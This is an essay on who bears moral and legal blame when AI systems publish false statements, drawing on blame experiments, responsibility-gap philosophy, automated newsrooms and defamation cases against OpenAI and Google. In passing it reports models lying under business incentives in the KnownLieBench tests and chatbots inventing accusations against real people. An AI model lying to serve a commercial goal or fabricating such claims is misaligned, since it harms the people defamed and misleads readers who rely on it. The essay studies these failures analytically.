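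Only the last of these clearly requires the wrongdoer to have feelings. We judge how people acted even when they feel no guilt, and sometimes judge them more harshly because of it. Resentment is the blamer's feeling, but it is usually a response to another person's attitude. If the outlet's system has no attitude towards Reyes, she may be resenting an attitude that doesn't exist.

People demand apologies from companies, even though a company can't feel sorry any more than an AI system can. The usual explanation is that a company's directors and staff can feel sorry on its behalf. Defenders of machine responsibility could argue instead that blame is worthwhile if it changes what the machine does next. That change would have to come from the system's grasp of the criticism, because a software update also changes what a machine does, and nobody considers an update a form of blame.

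The objection that the system has nothing to lose depends partly on how people build it. Bertina and Shakeri (2026), in *Irresponsible Counselors*, point out that a language model by itself carries nothing over from one call to the next, so it has no moral history, though the product built around it may keep records for years. They regard the resulting stability as a feature of the product, not as a sign that there is anyone inside it. Even an agent with a reputation to lose might not care about losing it.

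*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that accountability can't pass to machines, without relying on claims about their inner capacities. It describes accountability as a standing that people give each other by keeping track of who has committed to what. But if people confer this standing, the paper needs a further argument to show that they couldn't confer it on a machine, and in experiments many people seem quite willing to do so.

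### What people say when a robot lies

Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, gave 333 people in the United States a story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want anyone to disturb her, so he tells the guest she isn't in the hotel. Some participants read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot that could make its own decisions. In half the stories the manager was in her office, and in the other half she had just gone out, which made Ken's statement accidentally true. Each participant read one version. The table gives the share who answered yes to each question. Kneer's regression results imply the figures in the last two rows.

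| | Human, false statement | Robot, false statement | Human, true statement | Robot, true statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did Ken lie? | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Did he intend to deceive the guest? | 83% | 85% | 97% | 78% |
| Did he actually deceive the guest? | 98% | 97% | 16% | 18% |

When the statement was false, people judged the robot and the human almost identically. When it was true, they were less willing to say that the robot had intended to deceive than that the human had (φ = 0.28, a small to medium effect). The gap in judgments of lying was smaller (φ = 0.13) and could have been due to chance. People also rated how much blame Ken deserved on a scale from 1 to 7. Whether Ken was a human or a robot accounted for about 0.1% of the variation in those ratings, compared with about 5% for whether his statement was true.

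Stuart and Kneer tested blame for a physical harm. They told 513 people about Jarvis, who manages potato fields with a new fertilizer that pollutes the groundwater. In different versions of the story, Jarvis was a human employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or didn't. Either a dry season left many people seriously ill, or heavy rain diluted the fertilizer and nobody suffered. The table shows how much of the variation in moral ratings each factor accounted for, with the other factors set aside.

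| | Wrongness of the action | Blame for Jarvis |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Jarvis knew | 18.9% | 21.9% |
| Human, company or robot | 0.1% | 3.8% |
| Whether people fell ill | 1.8% | 0.2% |

Jarvis's knowledge mattered far more than whether Jarvis was a human or a robot. To check whether people meant literally that the robot knew, Stuart and Kneer also let them rate weaker wordings, such as that it "knew" in quotation marks or merely "had information". People didn't prefer these wordings for the robot any more than for the human.

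Participants did judge the robot differently in one way, blaming it less than the human or the company when people fell ill. If it had known of the risk, they even blamed it less when people fell ill than when the rain prevented any harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that once somebody has suffered, people look for a human who can answer for the harm.

These experiments differ from the Reyes case because their stories state what the robot thinks or knows, which is in dispute for a news system. They show that people will blame a machine if they accept that it knew what it was doing, but not that people would accept this about a language model. Stuart and Kneer also review a study of incidents based on real events, including a Twitter bot that posted hate speech, in which people typically found the AI system less at fault than a human. The BBC research on AI summaries is more relevant to false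 news, and audiences there held both the AI provider and the news brand responsible.

People may also mind some machine deceptions more than others. Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception* reports on a study in which 498 people each read about either a robot that lied, one that hid an ability, or one that gave signs of an ability it lacked. They disapproved most of the robot that hid an ability. An invented reporter with a human face and name is closest to the robot that gave false signs, though in the reporter's case the publisher is plainly the one deceiving people.

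### Evidence about blame, or a way out of it

Whether these judgments are evidence that machines can be responsible depends partly on what responsibility is. The ethicist Daniel Tigard contrasts two views: responsibility may be a set of discoverable facts about an agent, or it may depend on how we react to the agent and deal with it. If it depends on our reactions, what most people are prepared to blame is at least relevant, but if it is a matter of fact, most people could be wrong, as some of ELIZA's users were when they thought it understood them.

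The fertilizer experiment is a reason for caution on either view. When Jarvis knew about the pollution, participants attributed less knowledge to the robot than to the human if the dry season made people ill, but not if the rain came. The weather can't have changed what the robot knew beforehand, so these answers may partly reflect what participants wanted to do about the harm. Judgments about humans also vary with luck, so this isn't a reason to dismiss these answers entirely.

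Blaming a machine can also benefit the people who use it. Stuart and Kneer report that in their earlier experiment, *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), the more people blamed an AI system, the less they blamed its owners, users or designers. Kneer worries that this could protect anyone who uses deceptive robots for marketing or political smears. The lower blame for robots that cause real harm may limit the problem, but a company would still have reason to describe its software as an independent mind whenever something went wrong. List holds that nobody should escape punishment because "the algorithm did it".

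A sensible test of a company's claim that its AI acted on its own is whether the company would still accept that claim when doing so would lose it money. If an outlet says that its AI reporter made its own decision about Reyes, we can ask whether the outlet would also let that reporter refuse to publish a profitable story. An owner that can overrule the software at will can't plausibly deny responsibility for the result.

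### What legal personhood would settle

A legal person is anything the law allows to hold its own rights and duties. It can, for example, own property and be a party to a lawsuit. Companies are legal persons, but few people think that makes them persons in the moral sense. In 2017, a European Parliament report recommended exploring a similar status for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could be responsible for compensating for any damage they caused.

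Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, is considering something close to this. *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026) describes an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent would manage day to day. It could own property, make contracts, sue and be sued. A single owner would have to keep it adequately funded, but would otherwise not be liable for its debts unless the owner used the company for fraud or a willful violation of law. The company would have to log its activities. A state committee would decide which companies to admit to a supervised trial, and the program would end after 30 months.

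Nay's company, Norm Ai, leads the partnership developing the framework, and Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State, who would sit on the committee. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* calls this shared authorship "the catch". The AIC is still a proposal, and a state representative told Spotlight Delaware (2026) that the legislature would not consider it until 2027. Brensing (2026) describes a related plan to give AI systems legal personhood through existing company law. A pilot using EU limited companies is in development.

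Suppose the outlet that wrote about Reyes were an AIC. She could sue it under its own name, and its log might help her lawyer find out what the software had read. If she won, the money would come from the AIC's funds. If those ran out, she probably couldn't collect the rest from an owner who had followed the rules. The AIC would have to warn the people it does business with that it was an experiment, but Reyes never did business with it, so it wouldn't have had to warn her.

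An ordinary limited company already protects its owners in much the same way, as the lawyer who drafted the bill told Spotlight Delaware. But it normally has a human manager, whom Reyes could ask why nobody had checked the story. An AIC could pay her without having anyone who could answer that question. The law also doesn't need to treat software as a person to give her someone to sue. Ten days after Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez published their article, a Delaware judge allowed *Starbuck v. Google*, which names Google rather than its chatbot as the defendant, to proceed, according to Claims Journal.

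Other states are moving the opposite way. Idaho and Utah already have laws against recognizing AI as a legal person. Two identical Missouri House bills, *HB 1769* and *HB 1746*, would exclude AI systems from the definition of a person, declare them non-sentient for all purposes of state law and ban marriage to them. Such a law could prevent an outlet from arguing in court that its software was the legally responsible party. But it wouldn't change whether the software can feel or act on reasons, and neither would Delaware letting it run a company.

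## Which people are to blame when nobody meant to deceive?

Nobody at the outlet wanted readers to think that Ana Reyes had lost her job. If the software can't deserve blame either, her reputation may have suffered without anyone doing wrong. Some philosophers expect learning machines to make such cases more common. Others think we can nearly always find a person who should have taken more care.

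### When somebody did mean to deceive

A person who lies through software deserves about as much blame as any other liar, but may receive less. *Hiding Behind Machines*, an experiment that measured blame by punishment, suggests that acting through an artificial agent may help people escape punishment.

In several recent scandals, newsrooms published false work without meaning to deceive anyone. *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals about the future* (Nuñez, 2026) describes how a suspicious pitch led Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the Toronto magazine The Local, to a freelance writer who was placing fake stories with major newsrooms. The Mississippi Free Press published an AI-written column under the name of an author who didn't exist. According to *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such failures, the paper suspected nothing until an invoice arrived in a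 different name. These newsrooms were victims, but they may also have been careless, and we can blame the impostor and still ask why nobody had spoken to the author.

It is harder to judge an owner who tells the software that the site badly needs a scandal and doesn't ask where the scandals come from. The owner hasn't asked for a falsehood, but in the KnownLieBench tests, a business incentive alone made some models lie. An owner who knew of such results and gave the instruction anyway would be closer to a liar than to someone who made a mistake.

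### The responsibility gap

We usually know whom to blame when a product does damage. If someone burns their house down with a candle, it's their own fault, but if the candle explodes, it's the manufacturer's. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias argued that machines that learn don't fit this way of assigning blame. He imagined an office elevator that adapts to the traffic in its building and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, making her miss an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, because the elevator had changed its own settings since it was installed.

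We can set out the argument as three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour.
2. Nobody has that much control over some machines that learn.
3. The machines can't be responsible for what they do.
4. So when one of these machines causes harm, it may be that nobody is responsible.

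Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. He concluded that armies shouldn't use them, because a just war requires someone who can be held responsible for the deaths. Matthias thought giving up learning machines in general was unrealistic, and that morality and the law would have to adapt.

The Reyes item seems to fit the argument only in part. The model's developer had never heard of Reyes, and the outlet's owner hadn't seen the story. But Matthias was mainly worried about machines that go on learning while people use them, and so have to make mistakes. The outlet's model had finished its training before the outlet started using it. Unless the owner was also tuning it on something like clicks, the owner could have run it on a few hundred old stories and counted the errors. That would have given a fair idea of how often the system was wrong, though not of what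 it would write about Reyes.

### Is anything missing?

Johannes Himmelreich rejects the second premise. He argued in 2019 that military commanders can have enough control over an autonomous weapon to be responsible for the harm it does, because they are in command of it. The owner of an automated outlet is in a similar position, deciding what the software covers and what it may publish without anyone reading it first. Similarly, if the owner of a large dog leaves the gate open and the dog bites a postman, we blame the owner, even if the owner didn't know whom it would bite.

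Daniel Tigard denies that there is a responsibility gap. According to Danaher's (2022) summary in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, Tigard argues that if we can trace the harm back to people, they are responsible. If we can't, and the machine isn't a suitable target for blame, then there is nobody we ought to blame, so there is no gap.

The second half of this argument seems hasty. Suppose a newspaper replaces its reporters with software to save money. Before the change, a careless story was usually the work of a careless person. If there is no longer such a person, that is a result of the newspaper's decision, and Reyes could reasonably object to that decision even if nobody is to blame for the story itself.

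Peter Königs asked in 2022 when these gaps are supposed to occur, and why they should worry us if they do. It helps to distinguish what might be missing, and Danaher describes a European Commission report on self-driving vehicles that separates five possible gaps. After an accident, there may be nobody to explain publicly what happened, nobody to blame or nobody to pay. Beforehand, there may be nobody with a duty to prevent harm, or nobody who tries to take responsibility for the machine. In the Reyes case, the owner could explain, pay and change the system, so only blame is in doubt.

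Having nobody to blame can itself cause harm. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* describes Danaher's earlier argument that people want to punish somebody when they see harm. If nobody deserves punishment, they may find a scapegoat.

Danaher nevertheless thinks we should welcome some gaps when the choice is tragic, meaning that every option sacrifices something important and leaves whoever chooses with a moral stain, such as when a doctor can save only one of two patients. If a machine makes the choice, no person has to bear that stain. Newsrooms face choices like this too, such as whether to print a photograph that shows the public what an attack was like but will distress a victim's family. The Reyes item involved no such choice, because naming the right treasurer would have been better for Reyes, the readers and the outlet.

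### Twenty false items, but which twenty?

Suppose an outlet publishes 2,000 items and each has a 1% chance of being false. The owner should expect about 20 false items without knowing which they will be. If the errors are independent, the number will usually fall between 11 and 29, and the chance of having none is 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion.

Matthias dismisses this kind of knowledge in a footnote. He writes that knowing that 97% of elevators run within 1% of their best performance is no guarantee against errors, so it doesn't help us decide who is responsible. That conclusion can't be right in general. Someone who drives home drunk every Friday doesn't know which Friday they will hit someone, and we don't accept this as an excuse.

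However, knowing that some items will be false doesn't automatically make it wrong to publish them. Every newspaper editor knows that some of next year's stories will be wrong. Whether the risk is acceptable depends on how bad the mistakes would be and what it would take to avoid them.

Suppose that 100 of the invented outlet's 2,000 items accuse a named person of wrongdoing. An editor can check an item in 15 minutes for $10, and catches 80% of the false ones.

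| What the editor checks | Cost | False items expected | False items caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 2,000 items | $20,000 | 20 | 16 |
| Only the 100 accusations | $1,000 | 1 | 0.8 |

Either way, the outlet pays $1,250 for each false item it catches. That's a lot to avoid printing the wrong closing time for the library, but not much to avoid falsely telling a town that its treasurer is suspected of theft.

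Negligence means failing to take reasonable care, whether or not one notices the risk. Recklessness means knowing about a serious risk and taking it without good reason. An owner who never measured the error rate, and never thought about accusations in particular, would be negligent. One who knew that about one accusation in 100 was false, and published them all unread to save $10 on each, would be reckless. An owner who has somebody check the accusations but lets the software report library hours unchecked is taking an acceptable risk. If a false accusation is still published, it may be nobody's fault.

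The 1% rate is probably too low, since current assistants get even a single, clearly reported fact wrong about one time in ten. If 10% of the accusations were false, checking them would catch eight for the same $1,000, or $125 each, which would make checking clearly worthwhile.

Human reporters don't set a very high standard either. In research published in 2005, Scott Maier asked sources for local newspaper stories to check those stories for mistakes, and they found at least one in about 60% of them. Most of the mistakes were presumably small, and sources sometimes call a story wrong because they dislike it, so we can't compare this figure with the invented 1%. Still, it suggests that demanding perfection from automated outlets would be unfair.

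Even at the same error rate, though, automated mistakes differ from a reporter's in ways that matter for blame. A reporter who confuses two towns will probably be more careful next time, but a program that groups documents because they share a county and a job title will do it again whenever the same conditions arise. Once Reyes has complained, the owner knows about a particular fault, not just a general error rate, so a second case like hers would be much harder to excuse. Software also lets one person publish far more, and an owner who doubles the number of stories at the same error rate doubles the number of people the outlet misreports on.

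### Who could have stopped it?

The model's developer could foresee that it would sometimes write false stories, though it could not have foreseen this one. The developer could have trained the model to admit doubt more readily, and it ought to tell customers how often the model makes mistakes. Matthias himself allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a learning elevator without proper warnings. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, a 2025 paper about developers, objects to Tigard's suggestion that we can hold designers to account afterwards or fix the system. Neural networks are so opaque that it can be hard to establish which harms they caused, and repairs don't stop a developer from releasing an unsafe product in the first place. In the Reyes case, the model's developer is more responsible for the citation than for the merging of the two towns, because it had nothing to do with the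 program that merged them.

Whoever wrote the model's instructions asked for a short news item and a source. They could have told it to leave out any name that didn't appear in the source, or to report back if the documents were unclear. Germani and Spitale (2026), in *The Ethics of Prompt Engineering*, recommend asking a model to separate facts from hypotheses and to admit what it doesn't know, but they point out that no prompt can guarantee the truth. People who use an AI assistant write the prompt themselves, and can easily lead it to explain something that never happened by asking a question like "Why did the town suspend Ana Reyes?"

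The newspaper that reported the suspension of the neighbouring town's treasurer did nothing wrong. It named the right person, and it could hardly have prevented somebody else's software from misreading the story. A source that plants a falsehood hoping AI systems will repeat it is clearly to blame, as in any other deception.

Readers who believed the item did what people normally do with local news. Someone who forwarded it to Reyes's bank would have had more reason to check first, particularly if the site labeled its stories as AI-generated. But such a label does very little for Reyes, because she is the one who suffers if readers ignore the warning.

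An editor would have been well placed to catch the error, but the outlet didn't have one. Some automated outlets do. According to Abu-Fadel (2026), in *AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents are already publishing news*, the founder of the Tucson Daily Brief in Arizona edits and fact-checks every draft about town hall meetings, while routine items go out automatically. At Montreal's Journal Métro, the editor-in-chief verifies every AI-generated draft. (The site's AI writer drafted this article too, and Abu-Fadel edited it.)

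The owner deserves most of the blame. The owner chose to publish accusations that nobody had read, could foresee that some would be false, and could have prevented most of the harm cheaply. Under Poynter's *Template for a public newsroom generative AI policy* (2025), which newsrooms can adapt, journalists remain responsible for everything they publish, and material that no human reviews first is subject to clear safeguards and regular monitoring. The Reyes outlet checked only that a link opened and that a name appeared somewhere, which falls well short of that standard.

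Matthias anticipates the reply that a human should check everything. One of his examples is a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no senior pathologist. He says nobody would need the machine if an expert were available to check every diagnosis. This is a good argument in remote areas, where the alternative may be no diagnosis at all, but it's a poor excuse for a news site. The town could have waited a day to learn about its treasurer, or the outlet could have given the story to a reporter who could make calls to check it.

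### Many hands, and the nearest one

One person owned and ran the outlet in this version of the Reyes story. In a larger company, a contractor might have written the grouping program and a consultant the instructions. An executive might have set the target of 2,000 stories, and a manager might have cancelled the human review to meet it. Each contributed a little, and each could say that someone else's check should have caught the mistake. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Computing and Moral Responsibility* says that the more complex a system is, the harder it is to say afterwards who was responsible for what.

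Despite this problem, several people can each deserve some blame, including whoever decided to organize the work so that every check depended on another. But the problem makes it tempting to blame the person whose involvement is easiest to see. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Similarly, the person nearest to an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure and protect the company behind it, even if that person had very little control.

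Editors of AI-written news could easily be blamed for errors they had no time to catch. An editor who has to approve 100 drafts in an eight-hour day has less than five minutes for each, which isn't enough to read the sources. If a draft turns out to be false, the record will show that the editor approved it, but not that an executive set the quota.

The best-known newsroom failure of 2025 fits Elish's account fairly well. In May, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which were invented and credited to real novelists, including Isabel Allende. The Philadelphia Inquirer ran it too. A freelancer, Marco Buscaglia, had used AI to compile the list for King Features, a company that sells ready-made material to newspapers. Buscaglia said he hadn't checked it and the fault was entirely his, and King Features stopped working with him. The Sun-Times said its newsroom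 had neither written nor approved the supplement containing the list. It removed the supplement from its digital edition and told subscribers it wouldn't charge them for it.

Buscaglia deserved much of this blame, since he could have found the problem with a few searches. But so could anyone at King Features or the two newspapers. The Sun-Times said in its defence that its journalists hadn't looked at the supplement, but not looking was what it had done wrong. Readers had trusted the list because it came with their newspaper.

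In another case on Tobitt's list, the New York Times attributed a quotation to the Canadian opposition leader Pierre Poilievre that was actually an AI-generated summary of his views. He had never said those words. Nobody needs to understand neural networks to foresee that a summary may not contain a politician's exact words, and checking the quotation against a recording or transcript would have exposed the mistake. Even on Matthias's strict view, whoever put the summary in quotation marks had enough control to be responsible for the misquotation.

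Blame also tends to reach writers first when they break a newsroom's rules on AI. Tobitt reports that the Australian site Crikey took down a series of articles because their writer had broken its policy by using ChatGPT in editing. The Sydney Morning Herald removed an academic's article after she admitted using AI to write it. These writers made their own choices, so they weren't crumple zones in Elish's sense.

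### Two owners who accept responsibility

Pachal (2026), in *Every new AI launch is making the backlash worse*, argues that newsrooms need a named person whom people can hold responsible, as well as a policy on disclosing AI. Two automated outlets have tried to provide such a person, in rather different ways. The Reuters Institute covers both in its feature on agent-run newsrooms, which Nieman Lab republished on December 1, 2026.

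RuntimeWire, an American technology site, puts the name of its founder, Ryan Merket, on every story. He told the Reuters Institute that his editorial responsibility starts before an article exists, when he builds the system, sets its standards and decides what it may publish automatically. If a story is wrong or unfair, he said, "it is my problem to fix."

Merket had plenty of control over RuntimeWire's best-known scoop. He found the live captions of a talk at Black Hat, a security conference, in which OpenAI described how its agents had hacked another company. He gave the transcript to his system and decided that the news was worth publishing. The system did the rest. According to Gizmodo, Merket said this included the editing and fact-checking. The first version appeared about six minutes after he submitted the transcript.

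Other stories involve him much less. Salkever, an admirer of the site, reports that it published nearly 2,000 articles in roughly its first three months, many without any human intervention. Merket starts about half of the stories himself, and in a recent month he made the final decision to publish about six in ten. If that share held for all three months, the software made the final decision on about 800. So a reader can't tell from Merket's byline whether he read the story. Reyes, or anyone else the site gets wrong, can still see from the byline whom to complain to, whereas mail to We News's contact address bounced.

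Responsibility is also less divided at a one-person outlet. One man built RuntimeWire, chose its rules and signs its work, so he can't blame a contractor or a distant executive. But he says he already works 14 to 16 hours a day, and nobody can read everything at that pace.

Redazione Zero, an Italian general news site, goes further. Every morning, two AI agents that run on models from Anthropic and OpenAI gather the news separately. The system filters what they find, chooses the stories and writes them according to a public charter. Other AI programs check the facts and can block publication, and an AI editor writes a column explaining the day's choices. The publisher, a software developer called Emilio Salmeri, sets the rules but doesn't choose, review or approve any story before it appears.

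Salmeri nevertheless told the Reuters Institute that he is responsible for whatever the site publishes, and that its strictest rules apply where his responsibility is greatest. The charter bans all crime and court reporting, as well as medical advice and information about doses. Children must never be identifiable.

These bans are a sensible use of statistical knowledge. Salmeri can't know which of tomorrow's stories will be false, but he can predict which kinds of false story would do the most damage. The bans also offer a way out of Matthias's choice between giving up learning machines and living with a responsibility gap, because an owner can use the machine for some subjects and not others. But Redazione Zero's readers get no court reporting from it, and a free press is supposed to watch the courts. The bans also depend on the software classifying each story's subject correctly. A treasurer's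 suspension over missing funds could count as crime or as local politics, and if the system had filed it under politics, the charter wouldn't have protected Reyes.

Readers can challenge an article and get an answer within 48 hours, according to Abu-Fadel. Salmeri decides whether to correct or withdraw the article because, he says, "the system writes, but it does not rule on its own conduct." The site had published four corrections by October 2026, including one about a fact-check it had misinterpreted. That might mean the site makes few mistakes, or that few people report them. Nobody seems to have independently audited its accuracy.

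Accepting responsibility for a harm doesn't by itself make someone blameworthy, so it may not fully close a responsibility gap. *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* recommends that people in medicine take on responsibility that would otherwise belong to nobody, which it calls "responsibilization." Parents do this when they apologize for a window their child has broken and pay for a new one. They owe the neighbour the apology and the money, but offering them doesn't make the parents careless. Salmeri's promise works in much the same way. It gives people a right to an explanation and a correction from him, but whether he deserves blame for a particular story still depends on how carefully he designed and supervised the system.

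## How do courts assign liability for false generated statements?

Ana Reyes could lose a lawsuit against the outlet's owner over the item about her, even though he may deserve most of the blame. American courts ask what the people behind a false statement knew, or how careful they were, and those tests are hard to apply when no person chose the words. Courts in Germany and China have recently held people liable for generated text without asking whether anyone knew it was false.

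### What an American plaintiff has to prove

Defamation means publishing a false statement that damages someone's reputation. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, Judge Meghan Adams (2026) explains that a plaintiff in Delaware must show that the statement was defamatory, was about the plaintiff, reached someone else who would understand why it was damaging, and caused injury. One recipient is enough, so a chatbot's private answer to a single user can count as publication.

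The plaintiff usually has to prove fault as well, and the degree depends on who she is. A private person normally has to show negligence. Since the Supreme Court decided *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964, public officials who sue over a story about their official conduct have had to meet a harder standard, "actual malice". The Court later extended this rule to public figures such as celebrities and well-known activists.

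Actual malice means knowing that a statement is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is. Despite the name, it doesn't require ill will. The Supreme Court has held that a publisher is reckless only if it had serious doubts about the story, so failing to investigate isn't enough. The plaintiff must prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the "more likely than not" of most civil cases.

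When the publisher is a company, the plaintiff has to show that the people responsible for the statement had the required state of mind. Even if the plaintiff proved that a language model "knew" a sentence was false, they would still have to connect that knowledge to something that people at the company knew or did.

### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit, according to *Outcome in Precedent-Setting Libel Case Against OpenAI is Good Public Policy* (2025), from the American think tank AEI. ChatGPT accurately summarized the passages that Riehl pasted in. When he gave it a link to the full document, it replied that it couldn't open links. After he tried twice more, it produced a summary in which the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun rights group. ChatGPT had made up the accusation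 entirely. Riehl soon realized this, but Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia.

In May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason granted OpenAI summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the evidence leaves nothing for a jury to decide. She gave three independent reasons, according to Inforrm, a media law blog.

Cason held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as stating "actual facts". Riehl had seen OpenAI's general warnings about mistakes, and ChatGPT had told him that it couldn't read the document and had no information from the period when the document was filed. Walters had argued that warnings shouldn't excuse OpenAI. In Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* (2025), he compares the company to a neighborhood gossip who says, "I don't know if this is true or not, but …". This is a good objection to relying on general disclaimers,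 because people often believe gossip that starts this way. But ChatGPT's warnings to Riehl were much more specific, as if the gossip had admitted to knowing nothing about the person.

Cason also found no fault. According to the ABA Journal, she cited OpenAI's expert, who said the company led its industry in trying to reduce mistakes. *Walters v OpenAI LLC* (2025), a summary by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, explains that Walters showed neither negligence nor actual malice, which is a higher standard. To prove actual malice, he needed evidence that someone at OpenAI could have known that the specific output Riehl received would probably be false. He had none, and OpenAI's knowledge that ChatGPT sometimes made things up wasn't enough.

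Finally, Walters couldn't show that he had lost anything. He couldn't get punitive damages either, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

The requirement to show knowledge of the specific output is hard to meet when software writes and delivers text that nobody has read. It suits newspapers better, since somebody normally reads a story before it goes to print. In the critique *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, legal blogger Goldman writes that the ruling also seems to imply that taking steps against hallucinations always rules out actual malice. That can't be right in general, because a company could take many precautions and still ignore a letter pointing out a particular falsehood.

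Walters had a weak case because the only known reader didn't believe the accusation or pass it on as true, so his defeat is a poor guide to how courts would rule on stronger cases. Inforrm suggests that warnings may also count for less as people come to trust AI more. AEI defends the outcome, arguing that it encourages AI companies to warn users and encourages journalists to check what chatbots tell them, since a newspaper that repeats a chatbot's falsehood is much easier to sue. That works if a journalist reviews the output before it reaches the public, but nobody did at the outlet that wrote about Reyes.

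### Starbuck v. Google

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in October 2025. His complaint lists 22 statements he says Google's AI made about him between August 14 and October 17, including accusations of sexual assault and a criminal record. Google doesn't argue that they are true. Starbuck says he first complained publicly in December 2023, when Google's earlier chatbot, Bard, linked him to a white supremacist. He also sent Google's legal department two letters in the weeks before the 22 statements.

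Some of his evidence is the chatbot's own output. He says the output included admissions that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and had a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that he was asking the court to believe the output of an AI he accused of constant falsehood.

On July 24, 2026, Adams refused to dismiss the case. She wrote that the AI might be able to review and understand its own programming. It might therefore know, and have accurately reported, that Google had engineered it to defame people like Starbuck. "Sensational as that theory may be", she wouldn't disregard it before the parties had exchanged evidence.

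That isn't an endorsement of the theory, because on a motion to dismiss the judge decides only whether the plaintiff would have a case if his allegations were true. The judge must also draw reasonable inferences in his favor. In Delaware, a claim survives if success is possible, which is a lower bar than in federal courts, where the claim must be plausible. Adams says she isn't expressing agreement with the allegations. Google assumed, for this motion only, that AI output can be defamatory, and Adams takes no position on whether claims like Starbuck's are viable. Starbuck still has to prove actual malice by clear and convincing evidence.

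The chatbot's confession will probably be very weak evidence then, since models can fluently describe how they work without observing it. The figure for users should be easier to test, because Google may have logs to compare it with. Even a true confession would matter only for what it revealed about the people who built the system, and Starbuck doesn't need to show that the chatbot bore him malice.

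Starbuck's letters to Google look more useful. According to Adams, a publisher's refusal to acknowledge an error it knows about can be evidence of actual malice, and so can an invented source, which Starbuck also alleges. Adams hadn't seen the letters. If they listed the same accusations and reached people who could have stopped them, Google would have known about particular falsehoods, not just that its AI tended to make things up. Walters had no evidence like that. Google complained that the letters had gone to its lawyers and not its engineers, but Adams would not assume that the legal department has no responsibility for what the AI publishes.

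Adams distinguished Walters's case on other points too. Cason ruled after the parties had gathered evidence about which warnings Riehl saw, while Adams had no evidence about what Google's users saw. Delaware law also doesn't require a recipient to have believed the statement. Starbuck's case against Google can now proceed to discovery, in which each side has to hand over evidence. He also brought a similar suit against Meta in 2025, but Claims Journal reports that he later dropped it.

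### Whose words are they?

A German case from 2026 closely resembles the Reyes item. On January 20, someone searched Google for the name of a Munich publisher's online shop and the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. The AI summary above the links answered "Yes", said the business was known for dubious practices, and listed tricks such as luring customers into subscriptions. The software had confused the publisher with unrelated companies and cited a law firm's article that never mentioned the publisher.

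The publisher and a subsidiary complained to Google on February 2. According to the translated judgment on the marketing news site PPC Land (2026), Google replied the same day that it couldn't process the complaint at that address and referred them to an online form. They used the form, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

On May 28, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich, ordered Google not to repeat most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It treated Google as a direct interferer, someone whose own conduct causes the harm. German law lets a court order such a person to stop without finding them at fault, so the judges mainly had to decide whether the words were Google's own and didn't have to ask what Google or its software knew.

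PPC Land counts three grounds for the court's answer that they were:

- The summary did more than display links. It answered the question, organized the material in its own way and gave the reader advice, all in its own words. Google had introduced the AI, and only Google could influence its algorithms.
- It made claims that appeared in none of the linked pages, such as the connection with the other companies. The court gave this point the most weight.
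- If Google had to act only on obvious violations, the publishers might have no effective remedy. They couldn't sue the linked websites, because those sites had never made the claims.

The last argument depends on the other two, because a victim's need for somebody to sue doesn't show that the words were Google's. That need is better seen as a reason not to exempt Google.

Google had relied on earlier rulings that protect search engines. In 2018 Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a search engine has to act only after somebody tells it about an obvious violation, because nobody could use the internet sensibly without search engines and they can't investigate every page they link to. The Munich court replied that people can manage well without an AI summary. Google can also compare a summary with its sources without contacting anyone, though it hadn't done so even after the complaint.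 The court did not decide whether Google must do so before anyone complains.

### "Users can check"

Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can follow the links. The court answered that speakers are normally still liable for a false statement even if further research could disprove it. German press law already applies this principle to newspapers. Because some people read only the front page, a publisher can be liable for a headline that makes a complete claim by itself, whatever the article inside says. The summary was also complete in itself, and nothing in it suggested that it might be unreliable. The court added that the summary would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

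Cason gave warnings far more weight, though the facts explain part of the difference. One of ChatGPT's replies to Riehl was that it couldn't read the document, while Google's summary began with a confident "Yes".

The judges treated the claim that the publisher was known for dubious practices as an opinion because it mixed fact with judgment. German law protects even unreasonable opinions, but the court has to weigh that protection against the harm. It gave Google's freedom of expression little weight, partly because an algorithm had produced the opinion, so it expressed no one's conviction, and because offering it was mainly a business activity. The opinion also depended on the false connection with the other companies.

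So the German judges counted it against Google that no person held the opinion, whereas OpenAI had benefited in Georgia because nobody knew about the falsehood. The German remark doesn't settle whether language models have beliefs, because the judges were weighing Google's interest in free speech and didn't examine the model.

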